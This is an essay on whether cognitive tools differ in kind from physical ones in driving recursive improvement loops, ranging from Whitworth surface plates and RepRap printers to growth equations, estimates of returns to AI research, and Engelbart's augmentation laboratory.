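The algebra leaves out one shape, a saddle with two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low. Three identical saddles will fit in every pairing. Ash's remedy, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, is to repeat the comparisons with one plate of each pair turned by 90 degrees, so that high corners meet high corners and the plates no longer fit.

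None of the tools in this process has to be flat. The scraper only has to remove less metal than the error it is correcting, and the comparison shows where to use it. In step 3 the comparison doubles the error, which makes it easier to see. So the finished plates can be flatter than the file, the scraper or the original straight-edge, down to the limit of what the pigment can reveal. A workman can then use one of them to make more plates, which Holtzapffel considered much less trouble than making the first three. But according to CircuitousRoot, a site on historical crafts, the skill was still in demand two centuries later for finishing the best machine slideways by hand scraping.

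Someone defending step 4 could argue that a standard plate is partly a cognitive tool, like a tape measure, because it shows a workman where to scrape. That argument is harder to make for the lead screw, which moves the cutter whether or not anybody is looking at it. Lathes with good lead screws made better lead screws, and on Adler's test this one case is enough to refute step 4.

### Engines that burned the coal they helped to raise

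The Newcomen steam engine, which appeared in the early 1710s, pumped water out of mines. About half of these engines stood at coal mines, according to EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed*, where they could burn the mine's own coal. The Roots of Progress adds that this was apparently small coal of little use for anything else. *The Triumvirate* (2021) describes a wider cycle in which the coal was used to smelt iron, engines powered the furnace bellows, and some of the iron went into more engines.

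The loop mostly produced more engines of the same kind. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* counts 97 Newcomen engines built by 1733 and another 442 by 1774, yet the design hardly changed for half a century after about 1720. Some people tried to improve the boiler, but according to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, "no one seems to have thought of improving the engine". Cheap coal at the pithead may even have made a wasteful engine easier to tolerate.

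When improvements did come, they were large. Grace's Guide records that John Smeaton replaced an engine that did 4.6 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal with one that did 9.1 million. James Watt cut fuel use further by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. He also needed cylinders that did not leak, and got them from the Wilkinsons, who were expert cannon makers. Here again, better tools for making parts led to a better engine, but only after Watt had thought of the condenser.

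This loop does not account for the whole Industrial Revolution. A loop can exist for a century and still matter less than other changes happening at the same time. Nuvolari and colleagues report that steam made only a modest contribution to British productivity growth until at least the 1830s. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes the early growth in coal use mainly to industries that needed heat, with the steam engine arriving late.

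### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a complete copy of itself. This seems to lead to a regress, because a machine that works from a full description of itself needs a description that includes the description, which includes another, and so on.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one description in two ways. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* divides his machine into a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes the other three parts but not itself. The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The controller then starts the constructor, which follows the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. These new parts receive the duplicate tape, which completes the copy.

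This settled the logic, but the design relied on the machine's surroundings for much of the engineering. The physical version was to operate in a stockroom with unlimited spare parts. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes how it would pick up parts at random and put back any that its instructions did not call for. The chassis alone would have had about 32,000 parts, and von Neumann ignored fuel. The achievement also depended on what was in the stockroom, because a machine supplied with finished copies of itself could reproduce by taking one off the shelf. Von Neumann knew of this dependence and advised choosing parts "neither too large nor too small".

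Jones and colleagues built a more modest machine, the RepRap, a 3D printer that makes plastic parts, including many of its own. They ruled out printing methods that need lasers or inkjet heads, because a RepRap probably couldn't make those, and chose remaining components that were cheap and easy to buy anywhere. They estimated that about 4,500 machines had been made in two and a half years. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Edward Sells, a member of the team, reports that he had a printer make a full set of its printable parts, assembled them into a working copy, and then had the copy replicate.

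According to the RepRap project, its 3D printer can make 70% of its own parts. People supply the rest, including the electronic chips, and assemble the printer. The team deliberately modeled this arrangement on clover, which needs bees to reproduce and provides them with nectar. People would assemble new printers and, in return, get goods the printers made, such as coat hooks.

### How much a loop can do without the rest of the world

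The RepRap figure of 70% is a rough measure of the printer's closure, because a plastic bracket and a microchip each count as one part. It also depends on what counts as raw material. Jones and colleagues asked whether that should include a circuit board, a sheet of copper-clad board, or only copper, glass and resin, and decided to go by what a reasonable person would say.

Closure matters because a loop can improve only the inputs it makes. Suppose a printer makes parts that account for 70% of the cost of a new printer. Even if improvements to the printer made those parts free, the new printer would still cost 30% of what it did before. Any further savings would have to come from the people who make chips.

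Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that people who think about the future habitually expect too much closure, or self-sufficiency. One example is the household nanofactory, a machine that would make almost anything, including itself, from a few simple chemicals. By his figures, manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy, and the physical capital used in manufacturing made up only about 5%. Precise control of atoms would directly cheapen only that 5%. To get the rest of the savings, someone would also have to build quality control, waste disposal and error correction into a single device.

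Hanson thought such independence was possible but rarely worthwhile. The modern world is rich because specialists in different places make things for each other. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but groups that trade also improve, and the trading groups start far ahead. He drew the same conclusion about sudden takeovers by one company or country. These would require a technology in which progress depended only on earlier progress in the same technology, and he knew of none.

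Yudkowsky was more worried. In *Total Nano Domination*, one of the essays in his 2008 debate with Hanson, he noted that even someone who builds excellent software has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and can't improve either one. A factory that built things from individual atoms could make its own solar cells and take its materials from the surroundings. Its owner would then control the whole supply chain, and each improvement could spread through all of it. Yudkowsky accepted that this might come gradually, since machines can make 25%, 90% or 99% of their own parts and still need an expensive chip made elsewhere. But he expected races between such systems to be much less stable, because a small lead could grow quickly.

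These positions are compatible, since one man described what high closure would do and Hanson doubted that anyone would choose it. The physical loops described so far support Hanson. Maudslay bought in an engine, the builders of Newcomen engines long relied on just four ironworks for iron cylinders, and the RepRap team designed its machine to depend on outside suppliers. However, Hanson objects to small units that try to do everything alone. His objection is much weaker against a whole economy, which can have high closure and keep its division of labour.

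### Robots that build robots

Recent work on an "industrial explosion" considers closure on that larger scale. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, described a loop in which robots mine the materials for computer chips, build the chip factories and run them. The chips are used to train better AI systems, which design better robots. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought have since argued that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is roughly the reverse of step 4. In their *When will AI transform the physical world?*, AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without them, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. They also set out a case for an economy that doubles every week, subject to limits on natural resources.

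Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds a slower but still startling growth rate using more ordinary data. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, and can therefore also control robots. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, and a method, also von Neumann's, for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. With robots in place of workers and no new technology, output doubles about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

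The result comes mainly from reinvestment. Today there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also produce the workers, it would make sense to reinvest far more of the output. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. He finds that making the robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly affect the growth rate, and that reinvesting only half of output would still give a doubling every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because the robots don't exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

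Some tasks might be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer if people can move easily between jobs, but a weaker one if the remaining task takes ten years to learn.

Figures on robot production give some reason to doubt the fastest forecasts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the supply of precision gears would cap production at about 500,000 a year. It also found that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. An economy that doubled every week would grow about 67-million-fold in six months, the least time it now takes to build one factory,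 so weekly doubling would require factories very different from today's.

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help to build robots, so their forecasts don't refute Binder's. But robotic arms already help to build robots, and the number of arms made each year has been doubling only about every eight years. Low closure is a likely reason, since people still do most of the other work. Binder's faster loop depends on AI to replace those people, so in his account a physical loop reaches high closure only with the help of a cognitive tool.

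### Where the better design comes from

Binder's economy grows by making more of its existing technology. This repeats the Newcomen pattern much faster, and shows that the number of tools can grow without their design improving. Binder expects AI systems to invent better technology within a few doublings, but his calculation doesn't include those inventions.

In the other loops, too, the better design came from a person. While Nasmyth was helping Maudslay build a model steam engine, he had to make about 300 tiny bolts and nuts, some of them practically impossible to shape with a file. He thought of fixing a circular cutter to the lathe and turning each nut to present its six sides in turn. This worked so well that the factory soon had a larger version, and Nasmyth later sold the machine to other engineers. The lathe made the new tool possible, but had gone without one until Nasmyth thought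 of it. Other workmen kept using old-style wooden pole lathes, including one built in 1800 that was still in use in 1879.

RepRap relies on people in the same way. Its licence requires anyone who improves the machine to publish the improvement, so that other users can print the new parts. The printer will make a badly designed bracket as easily as a good one. Yudkowsky expected design to remain difficult even after nanotechnology had made manufacturing easy. He pointed out that programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to get the bits to do what people want.

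Living things are the major exception, since they reproduce and improve without a designer. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered copying alone trivial, because crystals do it, and wanted to know what a machine would need in order to evolve. In his scheme, a change to the machine's tape of instructions passes to every later copy, so a lucky error could spread if the environment favoured the machines that had it. Nobody has yet built a physical tool that improves itself this way in a workshop, where a random change to a lathe usually breaks it.

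Physical tools can also be used recursively, so step 4 is false as it stands. The remaining argument for a difference in kind is that someone still had to think of the better design in each of these workshop loops. But people have to do that with most cognitive tools too. A slide rule can help an engineer calculate the dimensions of a better slide rule, but it won't give her the idea of making one.

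## When a loop of improvement speeds up and when it dies out

Lathes help make better lathes, so the argument from recursion can't depend only on the existence of an improvement loop. A defender could still argue that loops through cognitive tools are strong enough to speed up by themselves, while loops through physical tools always fade. That claim is about quantities, and school algebra is enough to work out which ones matter.

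### Adding up the improvements

Suppose new software lets an engineering office test 10 more designs a year. The extra tests lead to better software, which adds k times as many tests as the previous improvement did, and so on. If the gain, k, is 0.2, the second improvement adds 2 tests a year, the third adds 0.4 and the fourth adds 0.08. Since each improvement adds k times as many tests as the one before, all the improvements after the first add k times the total, S. So S = 10 + kS, which gives S = 10/(1 − k).

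With a k of 0.2, the total is 12.5, only a quarter more than the first improvement achieved by itself. With a k of 0.9, the total is 100, which is still finite. When k is 1, every round adds another 10 tests, so the total grows without limit. When k is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

It is hard to tell early on whether a loop's k is above or below 1. After three rounds, a loop with a k of 0.9 has added 27 tests and a loop with a k of 1.1 has added 33. After fifty rounds, the first has added just under 100 and the second more than 11,000. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations of AI systems don't imply sustained acceleration.

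*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates k with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. There, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each early pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

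The count grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain determines whether a loop grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes.

### The research equation

In the engineering office, each improvement leads to one more and then its effect is spent. Real research carries on all year, and its pace depends on how many people are working and how much they have already found. Economists often describe it with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

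dA/dt = c · A^φ · R^λ

Here A is the quality of the tools, R is the research effort, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

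The exponent φ (phi) measures how past improvements affect the next one. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves the tools by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as the tools get better, because the team has used up the easy ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this effect "fishing-out" and the duplication of work among researchers "stepping-on-toes".

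When people do the research, better tools don't automatically bring more researchers. But if the tools do the research, as in Good's scenario, tools that are twice as good can supply twice the effort. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = c · A^p, where p = φ + λ. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so that the tools initially improve at 10% a year.

| Years | A when p = 0.5 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 1.5 |
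|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When p is 1, growth is exponential at 10% a year. When p is 0.5, the tools keep improving, but the rate falls to about 5% a year by year 19. When p is 1.5, the rate rises to 200% a year by year 19, and A passes every finite number before year 20.

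A research loop with p below 1 therefore dies out in a weaker sense than the office's loop did. Its growth rate falls towards zero, but A still grows without limit in this equation because the research never stops.

Some economists write the condition for speeding up as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to φ + λ > 1, because subtracting φ from both sides gives λ > 1 − φ, and dividing by the positive number 1 − φ gives the fraction. Both conditions identify the same loops as speeding up, but the sum and the fraction can differ away from the threshold. If λ and φ are both 0.75, the sum p is 1.5 and the fraction is 3.

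The gain, k, is λ/(1 − φ). Each doubling of the total research effort so far brings k doublings in the quality of the tools. If the tools do the research, their improvement brings k further doublings of effort.

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is also easier to estimate, because λ and φ don't have to be measured separately. Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of the tools, c · A^(φ−1) · R^λ. This rate stays constant only if the growth of R^λ offsets the decline of A^(φ−1), so λ times the growth rate of R must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. In a period of steady growth, the fraction therefore equals the growth rate of the tools divided by the growth rate of research effort.

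Infinite quality in year 20 is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and he attributes the infinity to the assumption that improvements feed back instantly. He recounts an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in which computers take two years to double in speed. If programs running on those computers then improve them, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

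A loop can reach infinity by a fixed date only if its rounds keep getting shorter without limit, but building a chip factory or training an AI system takes time. Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, no loop can do this, however large each improvement is. Such a loop can still grow faster than any exponential. A loop could also be dangerous without growing that fast, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

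### Copying tools and improving them

By contrast, a loop that only copies tools can stop growing. In a hypothetical factory, 100 workers use machines to build more machines. To find how many they build each year, multiply the number of machines by the number of workers, take the square root, and divide by five. A tenth of the machines wear out each year. With 100 machines, the workers build 20 and lose 10, so the factory grows. With 400 machines, they build 40 and lose 40, so it stops growing. Each added machine helps less because there are still only 100 workers to operate them all.

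Now suppose robots replace the workers, and the factory builds enough robots to operate every machine. With 100 machines it builds 20 and loses 10, and with 400 it builds 80 and loses 40. It grows by 10% a year at any size, so the time it takes to double stays at about seven years. Binder's robot economy grows this way, though much faster. To raise the growth rate, someone has to improve the machines.

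The mathematics differs because people can use an idea any number of times. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling every input to a factory will at least double its output, since the factory can do the same things twice. Two research teams that do the same things produce only one idea between them. But a better lathe design can improve every lathe built from then on, whereas copying a lathe adds only one lathe. So the exponent is about 1 at best for copying, but can be well below or above 1 for improving.

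Tools for thinking and tools for strength can both take part in either copying or improving, so the distinction between these two activities isn't the difference in kind that the argument from recursion requires. Installing the same calculator program on a million phones doesn't lead to a better calculator, but Maudslay's lathes helped to make better lathes.

Physical tools may have helped a loop to cross the threshold. Ord describes a study by the economist Michael Kremer (1993) of population and technology growth over the last million years. Kremer found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people, and his equations gave the same kind of runaway curve as a p above 1. The usual explanation is that better techniques fed more people, who then had more ideas. Ploughs and irrigation presumably provided much of the extra food. This loop also needed human minds, as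 did every loop that ran through thinking tools such as writing or slide rules.

It is also misleading to assign a gain to a single tool. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when several loops run through the same tools, their gains add up. Suppose AI systems improve their own software with a gain of 0.6, and also earn money that buys more chips, with a gain of 0.5. Either loop would fade alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1 and speed up. There is no good reason to credit this acceleration to the software rather than to the chip factories.

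Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, used trends in AI progress to simulate what happens when AI does all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors. In their simulation, growth became infinite within six years.

So a gain of 1 is a threshold that loops through either sort of tool might cross, and crossing it would make at most a superficial difference in kind. Loops through cognitive tools could still be the most likely to cross it now.

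### Estimates of the returns

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared progress with research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ was well below 1 in these industries, so steady progress there takes ever more research. This counts against an explosion driven by a fixed number of human researchers. It doesn't settle what would happen if tools did the research, because λ would then matter too. For example, a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6 would give a p of 1.1.

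For AI software, researchers have mostly estimated the fraction λ/(1 − φ), which they call the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if doubling the number quadruples the efficiency.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the returns by comparing how fast software efficiency and research inputs had grown. Davidson and Tom Houlden later made another estimate from computer vision, in which programs interpret images. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a survey of estimation methods, which also covers chess programs.

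The newest estimate is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, who lists it alongside the earlier ones.

| Estimate | Software studied | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
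| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it.

Tadepalli estimates that AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so they could do the same work with 40% of the previous year's computing. The staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. In continuous growth rates these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore slightly more than doubled efficiency.

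The growth in efficiency is the weak part of the calculation. Tadepalli pools four estimates of it, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17. The highest comes from the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The lowest comes from retraining old designs with and without particular innovations, and counts only the gains that don't depend on a model's size. Used alone, the highest estimate would give returns of about 1.4, which means the loop speeds up, while the lowest would give about 0.1, which means there is hardly any loop.

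Tadepalli's condition requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take over more tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work.

When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, the capability condition held in 85% of draws, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. He doesn't regard the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

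Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already above the threshold. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, the loop speeds up by itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves), based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. This corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.6, which would turn an improvement of 10 units into one of 25 but is too small to keep the loop going. They note that the figure has been rising.

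These two results are compatible because they measure different things. Tadepalli estimates whether the trends are fast enough to produce an acceleration eventually, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's tools contribute. A loop could be well below the threshold while AI does a modest part of the research, and cross the threshold once AI does most of the work.

### Bottlenecks

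The estimates of returns to software mostly assume that extra research effort can be put to use. AI researchers need computers as well as ideas, because they test ideas by training models. If a company suddenly gained a million capable AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for a chip.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for computing. If it substitutes easily, perhaps because good researchers design smaller experiments, the condition for an explosion is still φ + λ > 1. If it doesn't, φ alone must exceed 1. They find φ > 1 implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

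They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company responds by spending a larger share of its budget on computing, then computing and labour are substitutes, and the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can replace computing quite easily.

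Their second model counts experiments instead of calculations, and assumes that useful experiments must grow with the latest AI systems. As the systems grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same records therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether small experiments are enough.

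The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing companies used for research, so they assumed that it was a third of what each company used for training, every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both results could be wrong.

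Training time is another possible bottleneck. A new AI system can take months to train, and a loop that has to wait for each training run can't go faster than that. Eth and Davidson reply that better software has historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the waits might keep getting shorter.

Trammell is less sure that this can continue, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He imagines a robot factory that hires every engineer in the world to improve its productivity. Its productivity wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would need to find a change, make it, test it and start again. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at the same time.

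In Trammell's model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual explosion occurs. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve more slowly still, growth is faster than before but never becomes explosive. Nobody has measured which case applies, though he suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI systems the same research problem and seeing when extra members stop helping.

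A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI system takes two steps of 50 days each, and AI is good at improving only the first. Even if AI cuts that step to nothing, training still takes 50 days, so it is only twice as fast as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check. They add that some improvements have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

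### Yudkowsky's returns and Chollet's objection

Yudkowsky argued that the whole dispute about an intelligence explosion depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms. He set out three possible answers, which correspond to a k below 1, slightly above 1 and far above 1.

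In the first case, which Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle, each further gain takes exponentially more work. If the gain equals the number of zeros in the amount of work, a million units of work bring a gain of six, and reinvesting those six units brings almost nothing. In the second case, AI gradually takes over work in the world economy, which keeps growing exponentially but at a faster rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the third case, one AI system improves its own software so quickly that it doesn't need new chip factories to keep going, much as prompt neutrons can sustain a chain reaction without the delayed ones.

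Yudkowsky's argument for the third case is that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend past growth, but it doesn't establish that k is above 1, because returns on brain improvements could also diminish quickly.

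The AI researcher François Chollet objected in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that science already improves itself without exploding. Scientists use instruments, mathematics and computers to improve those same tools, so they have been running an improvement loop for centuries. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace, as science does.

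Whether progress is linear depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Yudkowsky replied less technically in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the perspective of 1517.

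Even if everyone agreed on a measure, steady progress in science wouldn't show that the returns are below 1. For most of the history of science, people supplied the research effort, and its growth didn't depend directly on how good their tools were. If effort grows by 4% a year, the returns are 0.5 if tools improve by 2% and 1.5 if they improve by 6%. Both cases look like steady progress, and they would diverge only once the tools started to supply the effort.

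Chollet's second argument holds up better. He wrote, in a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A brilliant AI researcher without chips is in roughly this position, and so is a brilliant engineer whose factory takes two years to build. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, Chollet is right about AI research, at least until someone finds a way to learn as much from smaller experiments.

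Chollet also held that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in civilisation. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that people have never reinvested in their own thinking. They didn't alter their neurons, but they used wealth from earlier discoveries to pay for schools, libraries, journals and computers, which improved research. Yudkowsky could reply that these are slow and indirect ways to improve a thinker. But anyone who accepts step 2 of the argument, in which a pencil counts as a tool that improves intelligence, has to admit that this loop has been running since people began to write.

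## Engelbart's attempt to improve the people who improve tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, planned one of the few deliberate improvement loops. In the 1960s he ran a laboratory that built computer tools to make its own staff better at building computer tools. The staff produced early versions of much that computer users now take for granted, yet they never pulled far ahead of everybody else. This is the best historical test of an improvement loop with people inside it, though there is little agreement on why the loop stayed small.

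### The person and the equipment

Engelbart (1962) set out the plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force. He pointed out that a normal brain isn't enough to drive through traffic or request a book from a library. A person also needs what their culture provides, which he sorted into artifacts, language, methodology and training. Language here includes the concepts people use to divide up the world, and methodology is how they organise their work. Someone who writes a memo uses the idea of a memo, a typewriter, a habit of planning before drafting, and years of practice. Engelbart called this combination an H-LAM/T system, meaning a human who uses language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

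People joked during the study that Engelbart was looking for Ashby's "intelligence amplifier". He rejected the term at first, then accepted it on the understanding that the intelligence of the whole system is amplified while the person's native intelligence stays the same. So he needed only the weaker version of step 2, in which a tool improves what people can do while they are using it.

Engelbart expected large gains because changing one part of the system can make it worthwhile to change the others. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any line from an old draft. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can rearrange drafts easily might begin by putting down thoughts in any order, then keep files of useful passages, and then attempt arguments that used to be too complex to manage. He saw no reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness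 shouldn't match the gains in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart suspected that the physical means of handling symbols affects both a culture's language and how well its members think. Inventing a better pencil to test this was hard, so he and his colleagues made a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick. With an ordinary pencil, it took 20 seconds to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization". With the brick, it took 42 seconds in large letters, and smaller letters were slower still. Writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm.

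Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if nobody had ever had anything better to write with. Merchants and governments would have kept different records. Fewer people would have attempted long calculations and careful arguments, because writing them out would have been so tiring. Writing itself would probably have evolved to need fewer movements.

This is plausible, but the experiment measured only handwriting. It also can't show how much a better tool would help, because a bad tool can slow work down far more than a perfect one would speed it up. Suppose an essay takes nine hours of thinking and one hour of writing. A pencil that is ten times slower raises the total from 10 hours to 19, but a pencil that writes instantly only lowers it to 9.

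### Tools for the people who make them

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They could do realistic work alone, and it was easy to check whether a program worked. Above all, the laboratory needed programming for its own research, so any improvement would help produce the next one. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. Four to six people would develop better ways of doing the kinds of programming their research required. They would make quick, rough improvements first and use them to work on the harder ones. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another adapted them for people outside the laboratory.

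Engelbart (2002), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, applied the same idea to any organisation. An A activity is the organisation's main work, a B activity improves the A activity, and a C activity improves the B activity. In a hospital, treating patients would be A, introducing a better system for patient records would be B, and learning how to choose and introduce such systems faster would be C. Engelbart expected compound returns from C, because C makes B more productive, and B makes A more productive.

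Engelbart conceded that the returns to B eventually fall off, but gave no strong reason why the returns to C wouldn't do the same. The Doug Engelbart Institute summarises the strategy by saying that the better people get at their "collective IQ", the better they get at improving it. This would be true whether each improvement led to a further one a fifth as large or twice as large.

In the same 2002 talk, Engelbart compared computers to tractors, shovels and bulldozers. A shovel and a bulldozer both help a person dig, but neither digs by itself. The bulldozer helps more and takes more training. He contrasted this with automation, in which the computer does the job separately from people, and he counted artificial intelligence as automation.

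Engelbart came closest to deliberately building a loop in which people use tools to make better tools, but he didn't describe computers as different in kind from tools for strength. His loop depended on the tools' users also being toolmakers. Bulldozer drivers rarely design bulldozers, but programmers often write programs for other programmers, just as Maudslay's machinists made lathes for machinists.

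### What the laboratory built

Engelbart had several sponsors, including Bob Taylor, who funded him first from NASA and then from ARPA, a military research agency, according to the Computer History Museum. By 1968 the laboratory had a working system, which Engelbart and English described in detail in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968). One computer served 12 display stations, ten of them normally in the researchers' own offices. Each station had a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a five-key handset.

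The user pressed the handset's keys in combinations, like piano chords, which gave 31 signals. This let someone type short commands with one hand while pointing with the other. The handset became worth using after about five hours of practice. The group had also tested the mouse against a light pen and a joystick, and found the mouse faster and more accurate.

The system broke text into numbered statements, arranged like an outline, with links between them. A reader could show only the top levels, only the first line of each statement, or only statements containing certain words. A skilled user might change the view several times in a few seconds. For meetings, the group put six screens in the middle of a table for twenty people. One person controlled what everyone saw, and the others had mice to point with.

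The researchers used these tools to make more tools. They wrote their programs in outline form and developed special languages for changing the system's commands. The laboratory used links more than two decades before the web did, and Engelbart later said they had been critical for keeping track of its own work. In 1968 he showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, most of whom had never seen a mouse.

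After his early success, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, as Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008). Hanson adds that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

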